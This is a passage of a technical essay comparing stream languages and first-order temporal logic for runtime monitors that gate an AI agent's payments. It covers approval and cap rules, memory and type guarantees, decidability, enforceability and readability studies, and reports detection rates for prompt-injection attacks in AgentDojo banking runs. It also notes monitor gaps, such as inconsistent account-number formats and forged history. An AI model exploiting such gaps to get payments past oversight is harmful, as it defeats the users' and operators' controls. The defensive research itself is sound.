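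The stream version of the cap adds each payment as it arrives, so it counts two identical payments twice without needing the call number *k*. A monitor for the formula has to store each payment to distinguish new facts from repeated ones, unless it can rely on call numbers never repeating. After a thousand payments to A, such a monitor would store a thousand rows, while the stream version stores one number in `paid(A)`.

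Conditions are simpler to add in the logic than in the stream language. To apply the cap only after the session has spent $400, the rule's author joins a second sum to the formula with "and". The sum for each payee still covers the whole past, whereas in the stream version it starts late and misses earlier payments.

In both rules, the current payment contains the name the monitor has to find, so one lookup by key is enough. Neither rule therefore supports the claim that streams are weak at joins.

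### Some manager who did not create the payee

A join is harder when the current event doesn't contain the value that connects the facts. For example, many companies require someone other than the person who enters a supplier's bank details to approve the supplier. The corresponding rule for the agent is that it may pay *p* only if some manager who did not create *p* approved *p*.

Let approve(m,p) mean that manager *m* approved payee *p*, and let create(m,p) mean that *m* entered or replaced the bank details of *p*. In MFOTL, a violation is:

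```text
pay(p,a) and not (exists m. (once approve(m,p)) and not (once create(m,p)))
```

A payment names the payee but no manager, so the monitor has to search for one. The payment trace contains no managers, so a separate example with three managers, Kim, Lee and Max, is needed:

| Step | Event | Approved A so far | Created A so far | Independent approver | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | create(Lee,A) | – | Lee | – | – |
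| 2 | approve(Kim,A) | Kim | Lee | Kim | – |
| 3 | pay(A,50) | Kim | Lee | Kim | holds |
| 4 | create(Kim,A) | Kim | Lee, Kim | – | – |
| 5 | pay(A,50) | Kim | Lee, Kim | – | violated |
| 6 | approve(Lee,A) | Kim, Lee | Lee, Kim | – | – |
| 7 | approve(Max,A) | Kim, Lee, Max | Lee, Kim | Max | – |
| 8 | pay(A,50) | Kim, Lee, Max | Lee, Kim | Max | holds |

At step 4, Kim replaces the account number of a payee she has already approved. The rule exists for this case, since she could now redirect A's money to herself. Her approval and Lee's no longer count, so the agent may not pay A until Max has approved the new details.

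MonPoly uses table operations to find the payees the agent may pay. It takes the manager-payee pairs in the approval table, removes any that are also in the creation table, and drops the manager column, leaving only the permitted payees.

In RTLola, the instances need pairs as keys, because Kim may be independent for payee B but not for A. The inputs `creator` and `new_payee` arrive together when someone enters bank details, and `approver` and `approved_payee` arrive together at an approval:

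```text
output created(m, p)
  spawn with (creator, new_payee)
  eval when m = creator && p = new_payee with true

output independent(m, p)
  spawn with (approver, approved_payee)
  eval @pay with p = pay && !created(m, p).hold(or: false)

trigger @pay !independent.aggregate(over_instances: all, using: exists)
        "No independent approval"
```

The first stream records who created which payee. The second has one instance for each pair of a manager and a payee that the manager approved. At each payment, every instance of `independent` computes whether its payee is the one the agent is paying and its manager was not involved with the bank details. The trigger then combines the results of all instances with "or". At step 8, the instances for Kim and Lee are false and the one for Max is true, so the trigger does not fire.

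The word `exists` in the last line implements the quantifier "exists *m*". It is an instance aggregation, which combines the current values of many instances, whereas a sliding window combines the values of one stream over time. The tutorial by Baumeister and colleagues documents this operator, so current RTLola can express the manager rule. Instance aggregation can also compute a sum, count, average, minimum or maximum over the instances, or test whether all of them are true.

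The condition `p = pay` is easy to forget. Without it, the monitor would still run, but Max's approval of B would let the agent pay A, because the aggregation covers all payees. The condition would fit more naturally in a filter on the aggregation itself. In RTLola's source code, the parser has a construct for such filters, and the compiler can represent an aggregation over only the instances that meet a condition. The parser and compiler code doesn't establish that the interpreter can run such an aggregation, so it would be safer to test this before relying on it.

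The grammar in Baumeister and colleagues' paper on type safety has windows over time but no aggregation across instances. Their proof that accepted specifications can't fail while running therefore doesn't directly cover this version of the manager rule.

An author can avoid the search by judging each approval when it arrives. In the logic, this only moves the "once":

```text
pay(p,a) and not once (exists m. approve(m,p) and not once create(m,p))
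```

The approval event contains both the manager and the payee, so a stream monitor can look up `created(m, p)` at that moment and keep one truth value for each payee. But this checks a weaker rule, under which Kim's approval at step 2 stays valid after she replaces the account number, and the payment at step 5 goes through. Changing the weaker rule to the stronger one takes more rewriting in RTLola than in MFOTL, because the stream specification needs different keys and a different way of combining values, while the formula only needs one operator moved.

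The two styles become more similar again when a rule involves counting. Suppose the company requires two independent managers. In RTLola, each instance has the value 1 or 0 instead of true or false, and the trigger fires if the sum of these values is less than 2. This replaces "or" with "+", as Sánchez does, but across instances instead of over time. The specification must use `sum`, because `count` would include instances with the value 0.

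In MFOTL, the author counts the managers for each payee:

```text
pay(p,a) and not (exists c. (c <- CNT m; p ((once approve(m,p))
                              and not (once create(m,p)))) and c >= 2)
```

A shorter formula that looks for payees with `c < 2` would miss the worst case, a payee without any independent approval. Such a payee forms no group, so there is no count of 0 to compare with 2, and the payment goes unreported. RTLola doesn't have this problem, because its sum over no instances is still a number.

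A map also handles the manager rule. In HLola, the rule's author could store the set of approving managers and the set of creators for each payee, then use an ordinary Haskell function to search for a name in the first set but not the second. The search takes about one line, but the author has to write all the bookkeeping around it.

The claim by Kekatos and colleagues is therefore right in that MFOTL is more convenient when a monitor has to search for a value, because it needs one quantifier where RTLola needs pairs of keys and an aggregation. The claim is wrong if it means that current stream tools can't express such joins, and it doesn't apply to rules that need only a lookup.

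### Binding the payee in recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues measured how much it helps to track arguments at all. They took AgentDojo's recorded runs of GPT-4o on banking tasks and compared two rules on them, without running the agent again. The first rule fires on any financial call without an earlier approval. Since these runs contain no approvals, it fires on every financial call. The second rule binds the verdict to the payee and fires only on transfers to an unknown one:

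```text
transfer(p) and not once known_payee(p)
```

A payee counts as known only if its account number appeared earlier in the run in a structured field, directly after the word "recipient" or "sender". The attacker's account number appears only in the running text of an email, so the attacker isn't a known payee.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any financial call | 79.2% (456 of 576) | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
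| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% (403 of 576) | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

Binding the payee removed 5 of the 11 false alarms but also 53 of the 456 correct ones. The ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate rose from 1.80 to 2.92, so the second rule separates attacks from ordinary work better than the first.

With only 25 benign runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the false alarm rate overlap widely, at 26.7% to 62.9% for the first rule and 11.5% to 43.4% for the second. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled 700 benign banking runs from all the models in AgentDojo's collection. Binding the payee removed the alarm in 75 of these runs and added no new alarms. A paired test gives a probability of about 5 in 10²³ that chance alone would produce such a result.

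That number is less impressive than it looks, because the second rule is the first with an extra condition. It can only fire when the first does, so the result "75 to 0" could only have gone in one direction. The size of the effect is more informative. In the pooled runs, the false alarm rate fell by 75 in 700, or about 11 percentage points, roughly half the 20-point drop for GPT-4o alone. The 700 runs also come from 28 model setups with 25 runs each, so they are probably the same few tasks repeated by different models rather than 700 independent cases.

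A similar rule for email had a smaller effect. It fires only if the recipient has not appeared earlier in a structured field such as a contact or calendar entry. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, false alarms fell from 15.2% to 10.9% (from 7 to 5 of 46 benign runs), and detection fell from 42.5% to 39.2%.

These results support tracking arguments from one call to another, but the rule stops about a quarter of harmless banking runs, so it is not ready to block payments. Some false alarms are unavoidable because the rule can't distinguish a legitimate first payment to a new supplier from a payment to a stranger. A gate could return "ask" instead of "deny" when a payment breaks the rule, so that the user confirms each new payee once.

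The experiment can't settle the dispute between the two styles, because Kekatos and colleagues ran no stream monitor. These rates may not even come from MonPoly, since their list of programs includes a separate Python script for the payee rule. The payee rule has the same form as the approval rule, and in RTLola it would be a parameterized stream `known(p)` and a lookup at each transfer. Kekatos and colleagues say their rules about payees and recipients need MonPoly's strength in joins, but these rules never search for a value that the current call doesn't contain.

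Both styles depend on what the trace records about each call. Kekatos and colleagues could recover a recipient or payee from 38.8% of the AgentDojo runs, 58.4% of the STAC attacks and 5.8% of the R-Judge records. Some of the others may contain no payment or message, but if the log omits an argument, neither a quantifier nor a parameterized stream can match it.

Both styles also compare names as exact strings. If one call gives an account number with spaces and another gives it without, the monitor treats them as two payees. The approval rule then blocks a legitimate payment, which the user will notice. With the payee cap, the total is split in two, so A can receive up to $400 without an alarm. The code that turns tool calls into events should write every account number in one standard form before the monitor reads it. Both styles also fail if an attacker can forge the recorded history, because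 the monitor will then match the payment with a fake approval or payee record.

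## What can be checked before a rule is deployed

Before the agent makes its first call, tools can check whether the monitor might run out of memory or crash. They can also check whether any run can break the rule, whether another rule already covers it, and whether a gate can enforce it by refusing calls.

In stream languages, the best-developed checks are those on the monitor. In their 2026 overview of RTLola, Baumeister and colleagues require a monitor to be free of run-time errors and to stay within memory limits that don't depend on how long it runs.

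### A memory bound from the offsets

This Lola specification contains the session budget and an extra limit of $300 on any three consecutive events:

```text
total   :=  total[-1, 0] + amount
recent  :=  amount + amount[-1, 0] + amount[-2, 0]
trigger total > 500
trigger recent > 300
```

The monitor has to keep a past value only while some equation may still refer to it. The arrows of the dependency graph show how far back each stream is needed:

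| Stream | Arrows pointing to it | Past values to keep |
|---|---|---|
| amount | weight 0 from `total`; weights 0, -1 and -2 from `recent` | 2 |
| total | weight -1 from `total`; weight 0 from a trigger | 1 |
| recent | weight 0 from a trigger | 0 |

The memory bound for the whole specification is the sum of the individual bounds, which is three values. When pay(C,60) arrives at minute 8, the monitor has stored the total 390 and the amounts 90 and 180. It computes a new total of 450 and a `recent` of 330, fires the second trigger, and drops the 180. Stored as 64-bit integers, the three values take 24 bytes, and this doesn't grow with the number of events. The calculation relies on the equations using no future values, because a forward offset can leave equations pending until the run ends.

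The rate limit looks worse, because Torfah's objection applies to it: any number of payments may fall inside a ten-minute window. But the rule doesn't need the whole window. A payment is the fourth within ten minutes exactly when the payment three places before it is less than ten minutes old. If the input `minute` arrives with every payment, RTLola can check this with an offset:

```text
trigger @pay minute - minute.offset(by: -3).defaults(to: -100) < 10
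```

The trigger fires at minute 8 because the payment three places back was at minute 1, seven minutes earlier. It does not fire at minute 20, because the payment three places back was at minute 4, sixteen minutes earlier. The monitor stores only three timestamps, however often the agent pays. A limit on the money spent in ten minutes can't be monitored with so little storage, because many small payments can add up to the limit.

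### Memory that grows with names

For the payee cap, the graph shows one stored value per instance of `paid(p)` but does not limit the number of instances. If the monitor reads attempted payments, a manipulated agent could create thousands of instances by requesting payments to invented payees.

The author can prevent this by creating instances only for payments the gate allows. If payments are in whole dollars and the gate enforces the $500 budget, the agent can pay at most 500 different payees in a session, so there are at most 500 instances. The dependency graph doesn't show this limit, because the limit follows from what the budget rule means.

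MonPoly's table for `once approve(p)` also grows by one row for each new payee. MonPoly's safe-range check guarantees that every table is finite at every moment, but it doesn't limit how large a table can get over the whole run. A time bound such as `once[0,5]` lets the monitor drop old rows, but any number of approvals may arrive within five minutes. In DejaVu, a fixed number of bits limits how many names the monitor can distinguish.

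No choice of language avoids this growth. If *n* payees may appear, the approved ones can form any of 2ⁿ sets. If a monitor were in the same state after two different sets, it would give the same verdict on a payment to somebody who belongs to only one of them, and one of those verdicts would be wrong. So the monitor needs at least 2ⁿ states, or *n* bits, and no fixed memory is enough when the number of names is unlimited. Lola's memory bound for the budget rule is constant because that rule ignores names. A propositional formula also has a fixed bound of one bit per past-time operator.

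For rules about names, RTLola also shows the rule's author which streams use a fixed amount of resources and which use an amount that scales with the number of keys.

### What the RTLola types guarantee

A monitor with enough memory can still fail if it tries to read a value that doesn't exist. In RTLola, `hold` and offsets come with a default for this case. A synchronous access, which reads another stream's present value by its bare name, has none:

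```text
output large   eval when amount > 200 with amount
output excess  eval when amount > 300 with large - 200
```

The stream `large` has a value only at payments above $200. Since `excess` reads it only at payments above $300, the access always succeeds. If the author lowered the $300 threshold to $100, a payment of $150 would make the monitor read a missing value.

The type system that Baumeister and colleagues published in March 2026 is meant to prevent such failures. A stream's type describes when the stream has a value. It consists of a pacing type, which names the inputs that must arrive or gives a frequency, and a semantic type, which is a condition such as `amount > 200`. An access is safe if the accessed stream has a value whenever the accessing stream needs one.

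Parameterized streams need a further check, because `paid(A)` may exist while `paid(B)` does not. The type checker accepts a synchronous access between instances only if both streams take their keys from the same expression in their spawn clauses.

Errors in periodic streams can be harder to spot. In the paper's drone example, one stream averages the distance to another aircraft once a second, and a trigger reads that average at the same rate. But the trigger starts only when the aircraft comes close, which may be half a second after the other stream ticks. The two would then never tick together, so the type checker rejects the specification.

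Baumeister and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a specification is free of run-time errors. Stream expressions can contain enough arithmetic to make even implication between two conditions undecidable. Their checker therefore compares conditions by their text, and it rejects the harmless version of `excess` above even though `amount > 300` implies `amount > 200`. The rule's author can avoid the rejection by writing `amount > 200 && amount > 300`, or by using `hold` with a default.

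In return, every synchronous access in an accepted specification finds a value, whatever inputs arrive. This guarantee doesn't cover errors inside functions, such as a division by zero, because the proof treats synchronous accesses as the only possible source of failure. It also doesn't ensure that a stream ever produces anything. For example, the faulty equation `balance := approvals - payments` waits for an approval and a payment at the same instant. It passes the type check because it never reads any value, and so never reads a missing one.

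A separate check ensures that the equations have only one solution. Baumeister and colleagues extend Lola's rule about loops to the three clauses of a parameterized stream. Under the extended rule, `paid(p)` may refer to its own previous value, but a stream's spawn condition may not depend on the stream itself. According to *TeSSLa* by Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, an early version of TeSSLa forbade all loops, a restriction that a compiler can check immediately, and supplied counters as built-in functions.

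The type check is fast enough to run after every edit. On a 2020 laptop, checking five aerospace specifications of 9 to 15 lines took between 0.69 and 5.51 milliseconds each, and checking an 86-line specification of a no-fly boundary took 611 milliseconds. Artificial worst cases with up to 100 streams took under 18 seconds. The four payment rules would be among the small specifications.

### Rules with only true and false

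If every stream is Boolean, an algorithm can decide whether a rule can ever be broken and whether it follows from another rule. *Foundations of Boolean Stream Runtime Verification* (Bozzelli and Sánchez, 2015) shows how to translate such a specification into a finite automaton. Each state records the values of all streams over the few positions that the offsets span. The number of states can be exponential in the size of the specification, but because it is finite, an algorithm can search them all.

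A complexity class usually describes how much time or memory the search needs. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

| Question | Boolean streams | Propositional temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Does any trace satisfy the specification? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
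| Does one specification imply another? | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Do the equations have exactly one solution for every input? | in EXPTIME (exponential time), at least PSPACE-hard | does not arise |

The entries for temporal logic in the first two rows are textbook results. In the second row, streams have higher complexity because of a use of equations that a gate doesn't need. Bozzelli and Sánchez let a specification describe the set of traces for which its equations have a solution. For example, the equation `x := if ok then x else not x` rules out every trace on which `ok` is ever false, because no value of *x* then satisfies it.

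A gate's equations are well-formed and look only backward, so they have exactly one solution for every trace, and the monitor only has to store a few bits. To test whether rule 1 implies rule 2, a tool can search for a reachable state where rule 2 is broken but rule 1 has never been broken. This search needs only polynomial memory, so Boolean gate rules are no harder to analyse when written as equations than as temporal logic formulas.

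*Expressiveness and Complexity of Stream-based Specification Languages* (Scheffel, 2021) finds similar boundaries in TeSSLa. It restricts the language step by step and matches each fragment with a type of machine. With Boolean data, TeSSLa can describe exactly what deterministic finite-state transducers (finite automata that also produce output) can do. A fragment with comparisons of clock times corresponds to timed transducers, and one with a stack corresponds to pushdown machines. Without restrictions, stream specification languages are often Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a program can, so questions about a specification become as hard as questions about programs.

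### Two counters are enough

Two integer streams are enough to make some questions about a specification undecidable, because they can represent the counters of a two-counter machine. This machine has a fixed list of instructions and two counters that hold non-negative integers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, or test whether a counter is zero and subtract 1 if it isn't. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that these machines can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts.

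Here is a machine with the counters *c* and *d*:

```text
1:  add 1 to c, go to 2
2:  if c = 0, go to 4; otherwise subtract 1 from c, go to 3
3:  add 1 to d, go to 2
4:  halt
```

In Lola, each event carries out one instruction. The stream `line` gives the instruction that comes next, and `here` the one that the current event carries out:

```text
here  :=  line[-1, 1]
line  :=  if here = 1 then 2
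          else if here = 2 then (if c[-1, 0] = 0 then 4 else 3)
          else if here = 3 then 2
          else 4
c     :=  c[-1, 0] + (if here = 1 then 1
                      else if here = 2 and c[-1, 0] > 0 then -1
                      else 0)
d     :=  d[-1, 0] + (if here = 3 then 1 else 0)
trigger line = 4
```

| Event | Instruction carried out | c | d | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
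| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 (trigger fires) |

The same translation works for any two-counter machine, and the resulting trigger can fire on some trace exactly when the machine halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts, so none can decide whether an arbitrary Lola trigger can ever fire. This is true even for specifications that are easy to monitor. Lola accepts the translated specification because all its loops have negative weight, and the monitor needs to store at most three values.

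Real monitors store integers of a fixed size, so the number of states is finite and the question is decidable in principle. But two 64-bit counters have 2¹²⁸ combinations of values, so an exhaustive search wouldn't finish in any practical amount of time.

The payment rules are much easier to analyze. The session total never falls if no payment is negative, and the rule only compares it with 500. All totals above 500 therefore behave alike, so an analysis can replace them with the single value 501. In whole dollars, that leaves 502 values to consider. Undecidability requires something like a counter that rises, falls and is tested for zero, and spending limits rarely need one.

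### Is first-order temporal logic any better off?

Defenders of stream equations can reply that first-order temporal logic is undecidable too, because plain first-order logic is. On this view, unbounded data and arithmetic make rules hard to analyse in any notation.

The two-counter machine supports the reply, because MFOTL with aggregation can describe it too. The trace lists the machine's instructions. The formula requires each event to be the instruction that the program prescribes after the previous one, and the last event to be "halt". It allows the branch for "c = 0" only if the trace so far contains as many subtractions from *c* as additions, which two uses of `CNT` can test. Some trace satisfies this formula if and only if the machine halts. Deciding whether such a trace exists is as hard as the corresponding question for Lola, although a Lola monitor computes the machine's run and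 the MFOTL formula only checks a run given in the trace.

Time bounds can also make a rule language undecidable, even if its rules use no names or sums. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) points out that metric temporal logic, which has time bounds but no variables for data, is already undecidable.

The reply also compares whole languages, but an author cares about the particular rule being written. The approval rule belongs to an undecidable logic but is still easy to analyse, because it never compares two payees. If a trace breaks the rule with a payment to C, deleting every event about other payees leaves a trace that still breaks it. A tool therefore has to consider only one payee, and for one payee the rule is propositional. The same argument applies to the instances of `approved(p)` in RTLola, because they never refer to one another.

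Theory alone gives neither style an advantage. Undecidability only excludes a tool that always succeeds, so a more useful comparison is whether anyone has built a tool for each style that can prove properties of individual rules.

### When two caps make the budget redundant

Suppose a company allows its agent to pay only two suppliers, A and B. The $200 cap on each supplier then limits the session to $400, so the agent can never exceed the $500 budget. A tool can prove this with a simple induction, and one published extension of Lola supports such proofs.

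Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, in *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, add two statements to the language. An `assume` states what the author takes for granted, and an `assert` states what should follow. For the two suppliers:

```text
input payA, payB: Int, Int      // amount paid at this event, or 0
output sumA  := sumA[-1, 0] + payA
output sumB  := sumB[-1, 0] + payB
output total := total[-1, 0] + payA + payB

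assume <a1> sumA <= 200 and sumB <= 200
assert <a1> total <= 500
```

The label `a1` links the assumption to the assertion. The specification has no inputs for other payees, because the approval rule blocks those payments. It doesn't matter which two suppliers the company chose, since the rules treat all names alike.

The tool turns the equations into formulas for an SMT solver. To cover traces of any length without writing them out in full, it uses the solver to check that the assertion holds at the beginning, continues to hold from one event to the next, and holds at the end.

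This first attempt fails because, in the middle of a trace, the solver can assume only that the assertion held at earlier events and that the caps hold. It must therefore allow a state with *total* = 500, *sumA* = 0 and *sumB* = 0. A payment of $10 to A then respects the cap and takes the total to $510. No real run reaches that state, because the three sums start together and grow together, but the assertion doesn't exclude it. Looking further back doesn't help, since the agent could have paid nothing for the last hundred events.

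The author has to add the missing fact as another assertion:

```text
assert <a1> total = sumA + sumB
```

Now the induction goes through, with `[-1]` for the value one event earlier:

```text
first event:   total  =  0 + payA + payB  =  sumA + sumB
later events:  total  =  total[-1] + payA + payB
                      =  sumA[-1] + sumB[-1] + payA + payB
                      =  sumA + sumB
therefore      total  <=  200 + 200  =  400  <=  500
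```

Each line is simple linear arithmetic, which SMT solvers handle automatically, but the author has to find the extra equation. Baumeister and colleagues call their method sound but not complete. Whatever it proves is true, but it can fail to prove something true, as it did here at first. They compare it to k-induction, a related technique for the synchronous language Lustre. K-induction would need the same equation for the same reason.

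A program could check every combination of values, which would require no insight. In whole dollars, each of the two sums has 201 permitted values, so there are 40,401 combinations. In cents, there are about 400 million, and each additional supplier multiplies that number by 20,001.

MonPoly evaluates a formula on a trace but doesn't compare formulas. An expert could probably prove the same implication by hand in Isabelle, using the formal definitions behind VeriMon. The Lola extension is much better suited to routine use by rule authors.

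The evidence here also comes from the tool's own developers, who tried it on aviation specifications they had written after interviewing experts. The proofs uncovered safety-critical errors, including wrong default values in offsets and algorithmic mistakes that produced unexpected patterns over time. One assertion in their example is that an aircraft never activates two emergency procedures at once, such as opening a parachute while climbing for another landing attempt.

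The budget is redundant only while the assumption holds. With a third approved payee, the caps permit $600 and the budget matters again, as in the payment trace after D is approved at minute 19. Baumeister and colleagues also describe monitors that check the assumptions during the run and start checking the assertions when an assumption fails. Deleting the budget would save one addition per event, which hardly justifies the risk. The proof is more useful as a warning to the budget's author, who may not have meant to set a limit that can never be reached.

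### Violations that can no longer be avoided

Some analysis can only be done during the run because it depends on what has happened so far. Suppose the agent must stay within the $500 budget and pay D's $200 invoice before the session ends. After the payment at minute 4, the total is $300, which leaves exactly enough for D's invoice. At minute 6 the total rises to $390, which is still within budget, but every continuation now either exceeds the budget or leaves D unpaid. An anticipatory monitor, which also checks all possible continuations, reports the problem at minute 6, while an ordinary monitor reports it at minute 20.

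Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties*, build such monitors for temporal rules over data. Their monitors classify a rule as currently satisfied, permanently satisfied, currently violated or permanently violated. In their example, an agent looks for the cheapest concert ticket, and the rule requires it to end up with a particular €100 ticket. Once the agent finds a cheaper one, the rule is permanently violated.

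Their method works backward from the end of a successful run. For the invoice rule, it would go roughly like this:

1. After D has been paid, the total must be at most 500.
2. Just before the payment to D, it must therefore be at most 300.
3. Before any other payment of *x* dollars, *total* + *x* must be at most 300. Some *x* of zero or more satisfies this exactly if the total is at most 300.

The third condition is the same as the second, so the calculation stops. During the run, the monitor only has to compare the total with 300 until D is paid.

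The calculation doesn't always stop, because each step backward may produce a new condition. Gianola and colleagues note that the problem is unsolvable in general once rules contain linear arithmetic. They prove it's solvable for rules that only compare values, without adding them, provided the rules have no quantifiers and references between database tables don't form a cycle. The ticket example satisfies these restrictions. The invoice rule adds amounts, so this result doesn't cover it, even though the steps above happen to end.

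Perfect anticipation, where a monitor always reports as early as possible, is impossible for logics whose satisfiability is undecidable. If no trace can satisfy a rule, such a monitor must report a violation at the start. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* uses this to show that the monitor would decide whether formulas are satisfiable. By the two-counter argument, perfect anticipation is also impossible for Lola with integers.

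For parts of the languages, stream monitors currently support anticipation better than MFOTL monitors do. Gianola and colleagues list Lola among the approaches that support anticipation and describe the MFOTL monitors they cite as non-anticipatory. In his dissertation, Kallwies monitors Lola specifications symbolically when some inputs are uncertain, using assumptions about the system to narrow the possibilities, and discusses which fragments allow a perfect monitor of this kind.

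Anticipation doesn't help with the four payment rules. They only forbid payments, so an agent that has kept them so far can always keep them by making no more payments. Anticipation becomes useful when an obligation, such as paying D, can conflict with a limit.

### Rules that a gate can enforce

A gate can refuse a pending call, but it can't undo a user's action or make a missing payment happen. Refusal is therefore enough to enforce a rule if, whenever a call would break the rule, the trace without that call still satisfies it. All four payment rules meet this condition because only a payment can break them.

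The payment gate can't enforce two similar-looking rules by refusing calls. An agent can break "Pay every invoice within a day" by doing nothing, which leaves no call to refuse. The user can break "At most two payees may be approved" by approving a third, and the user's approvals don't pass through the gate. The redundancy proof depends on this second rule, so somebody has to enforce it where approvals are made.

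Some tools for MFOTL include this kind of test, so a rule's author learns before deployment whether the tool can enforce the rule. EnfPoly distinguishes events the enforcer can suppress, events it can cause, and events it can only observe. It accepts formulas from a fragment whose syntax guarantees that the enforcer can always react in time. A later tool, WhyEnf, can also act unprompted, for example by causing a required event before a deadline passes.

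If an enforcer is allowed to cause events, rules can conflict. For example, the invoice for D conflicts with the budget once the total passes $300 at minute 6. The realizability problem is to decide whether some strategy satisfies all the rules, whatever the user and the outside world do. According to *Temporal Stream Logic* (2017), this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for propositional temporal logic, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rules. Rules that only forbid calls avoid the problem, since the gate can refuse a call if any rule forbids it.

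Nothing in the stream work described here classifies triggers as enforceable in this way. But an author can write the gate itself as equations and prove that it works:

```text
allowed  :=  total[-1, 0] + amount <= 500
total    :=  total[-1, 0] + (if allowed then amount else 0)
assert total <= 500
```

Here *total* adds up effects instead of attempts. On the payment trace it reaches 450 at minute 8. The payment to D at minute 20 would raise it to 650, so `allowed` is false and the total stays at 450. The proof needs no extra equation this time. If the previous total was at most 500, the new one is too, because the total changes only when `allowed` is true, which requires the new sum to be at most 500.

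This assertion covers the budget completely, including the arithmetic. But the author has to write one for each rule and know which events the harness can stop. If the equations treat a user's approval as something the gate can refuse, the solver will accept the proof even though nobody can build that gate.

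## Which rules are easier to read and write

Every check before deployment starts from the rule as written. If the rule doesn't match what its author meant, the tools will still bound its memory, prove its assertions and enforce it. So people need to be able to write these rules correctly and spot mistakes in other people's. Proponents of stream languages and of temporal logics both call their notation declarative, which is supposed to help, but they mean different things by the word.

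### Two meanings of "declarative"

Designers of stream languages call a specification declarative because it is a set of equations instead of a list of commands. The order of the lines doesn't matter, and the equations have exactly one solution for each trace. Logicians usually use the word for a rule that describes the required behaviour and leaves out the state a monitor needs to check it.

Here are the approval rule, for payee A only, and the session budget in Lola:

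```text
approvedA  :=  approveA or approvedA[-1, false]
total      :=  total[-1, 0] + amount
trigger payA and not approvedA
trigger total > 500
```

In MFOTL, violations of the two rules look like this, for all payees at once:

```text
pay(p,a) and not once approve(p)

(s <- SUM a (ONCE pay(p,a,k))) AND s > 500
                               AND (EXISTS q, b, j. pay(q,b,j))
```

Both rules are declarative in both notations, in the stream designers' sense of the word. An author can reorder the Lola lines or the formulas without changing the verdicts.

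The logicians' sense distinguishes them. The Lola version has to define how `approvedA`, the monitor's remembered bit, changes, while the formula only mentions an earlier approval. The Lola budget fails this test too, because `total` is a stored number with a starting value. The MFOTL budget passes because it contains no running total, but it still needs the call number *k* and the last condition, which aren't stored state but have little to do with budgets.

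| Rule | Order irrelevant, one solution | No stored state in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in Lola | yes | no |
| Approval in MFOTL | yes | yes |
| Budget in Lola | yes | no |
| Budget in MFOTL | yes | yes |

The last column depends as much on the available operators as on the style. HLola's library provides `once`, so a rule's writer doesn't have to define the stored bit explicitly. RTLola's windows similarly keep track of the money spent in ten minutes, so the writer only has to state the limit.

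A temporal logic without aggregation has the opposite problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that past-time logic over plain propositions can't express a rate over a rolling window without a finite encoding. It recommends a first-order logic with aggregation or a stream language instead. Even "at most three payments a session" is awkward in the plain logic. This formula is true at the fourth payment and every later one:

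```text
pay and previous once (pay and previous once (pay and previous once pay))
```

Each additional permitted payment adds a level of nesting. A dollar budget would need a formula that covers every combination of amounts whose total exceeds the limit.

Failing the logicians' test seems less serious for the budget rule than for the approval rule. Most people would check a budget by hand with a running total, so the equation describes something they already know, but few would explain an approval rule by describing a bit that starts out false. This is a guess about readers, though several groups have tested them.

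### Experiments on writing and reading rules

The experiment closest to this dispute is by Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*. They gave 215 computer science students in Vienna five tasks based on rules for bank loans, hospital treatment and renovation work. Each student had to express the rules in one of three languages, which the researchers picked at random:

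- Linear temporal logic (LTL) is propositional temporal logic, here with operators about the future such as "always", "eventually" and "until".
- Property specification patterns are fixed phrases, such as "*a* precedes *b*", with known translations into LTL.
- An event processing language (EPL) describes a rule by an initial truth value and a list of queries that change it when they match.

Adapted to payments, "pay A only after approving A" looks like this:

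```text
LTL        (not payA) until approveA
Patterns   approveA precedes payA
EPL        initially temporarily satisfied
           (not approveA) until payA  ==>  permanently violated
           approveA                   ==>  permanently satisfied
```

The students received training material a week ahead, could use it during the test, and had 90 minutes. Three experts graded every answer for syntax and, separately, for meaning. The mean scores for meaning were:

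| Group | LTL | EPL | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| Students with at least a year of industry work | 31% | 44% | 49% |

The time students needed did not differ significantly between the languages. Their confidence did not reliably indicate correctness. Among the master's students who wrote LTL, 46% agreed that their answers were correct, but the group's mean score was 31%.

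EPL is the tested language closest to Lola. Both have a starting value that changes as events arrive, and Czepa and colleagues expected EPL to beat LTL because it separates the starting value from the changes. Their result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't rule out others. The EPL rules in the experiment also have no offsets and produce only truth values, and none of the five tasks requires a sum. The scores are somewhat encouraging for designers of stream languages, but they don't show that people find the budget rule easier in Lola than in MonPoly.

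Beginners did best with patterns, which are a way of writing temporal logic. NASA's restricted English for requirements follows a similar idea. The pattern catalogue includes "*a* occurs at most *n* times" but nothing for adding up amounts, so it would cover the approval rule but not the budget rule.

Reading experiments gave a similar ranking. In *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, Czepa and Zdun report that 216 participants saw finished specifications with a trace and decided whether a given truth value was right. Participants understood patterns best, then EPL, then LTL.

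### Where temporal logic misleads people

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied what people get wrong in LTL. They collected typical mistakes from 90 students and then tested three more groups with short questions about coloured lights or a toy locomotive. The groups were 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

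| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Reading: LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

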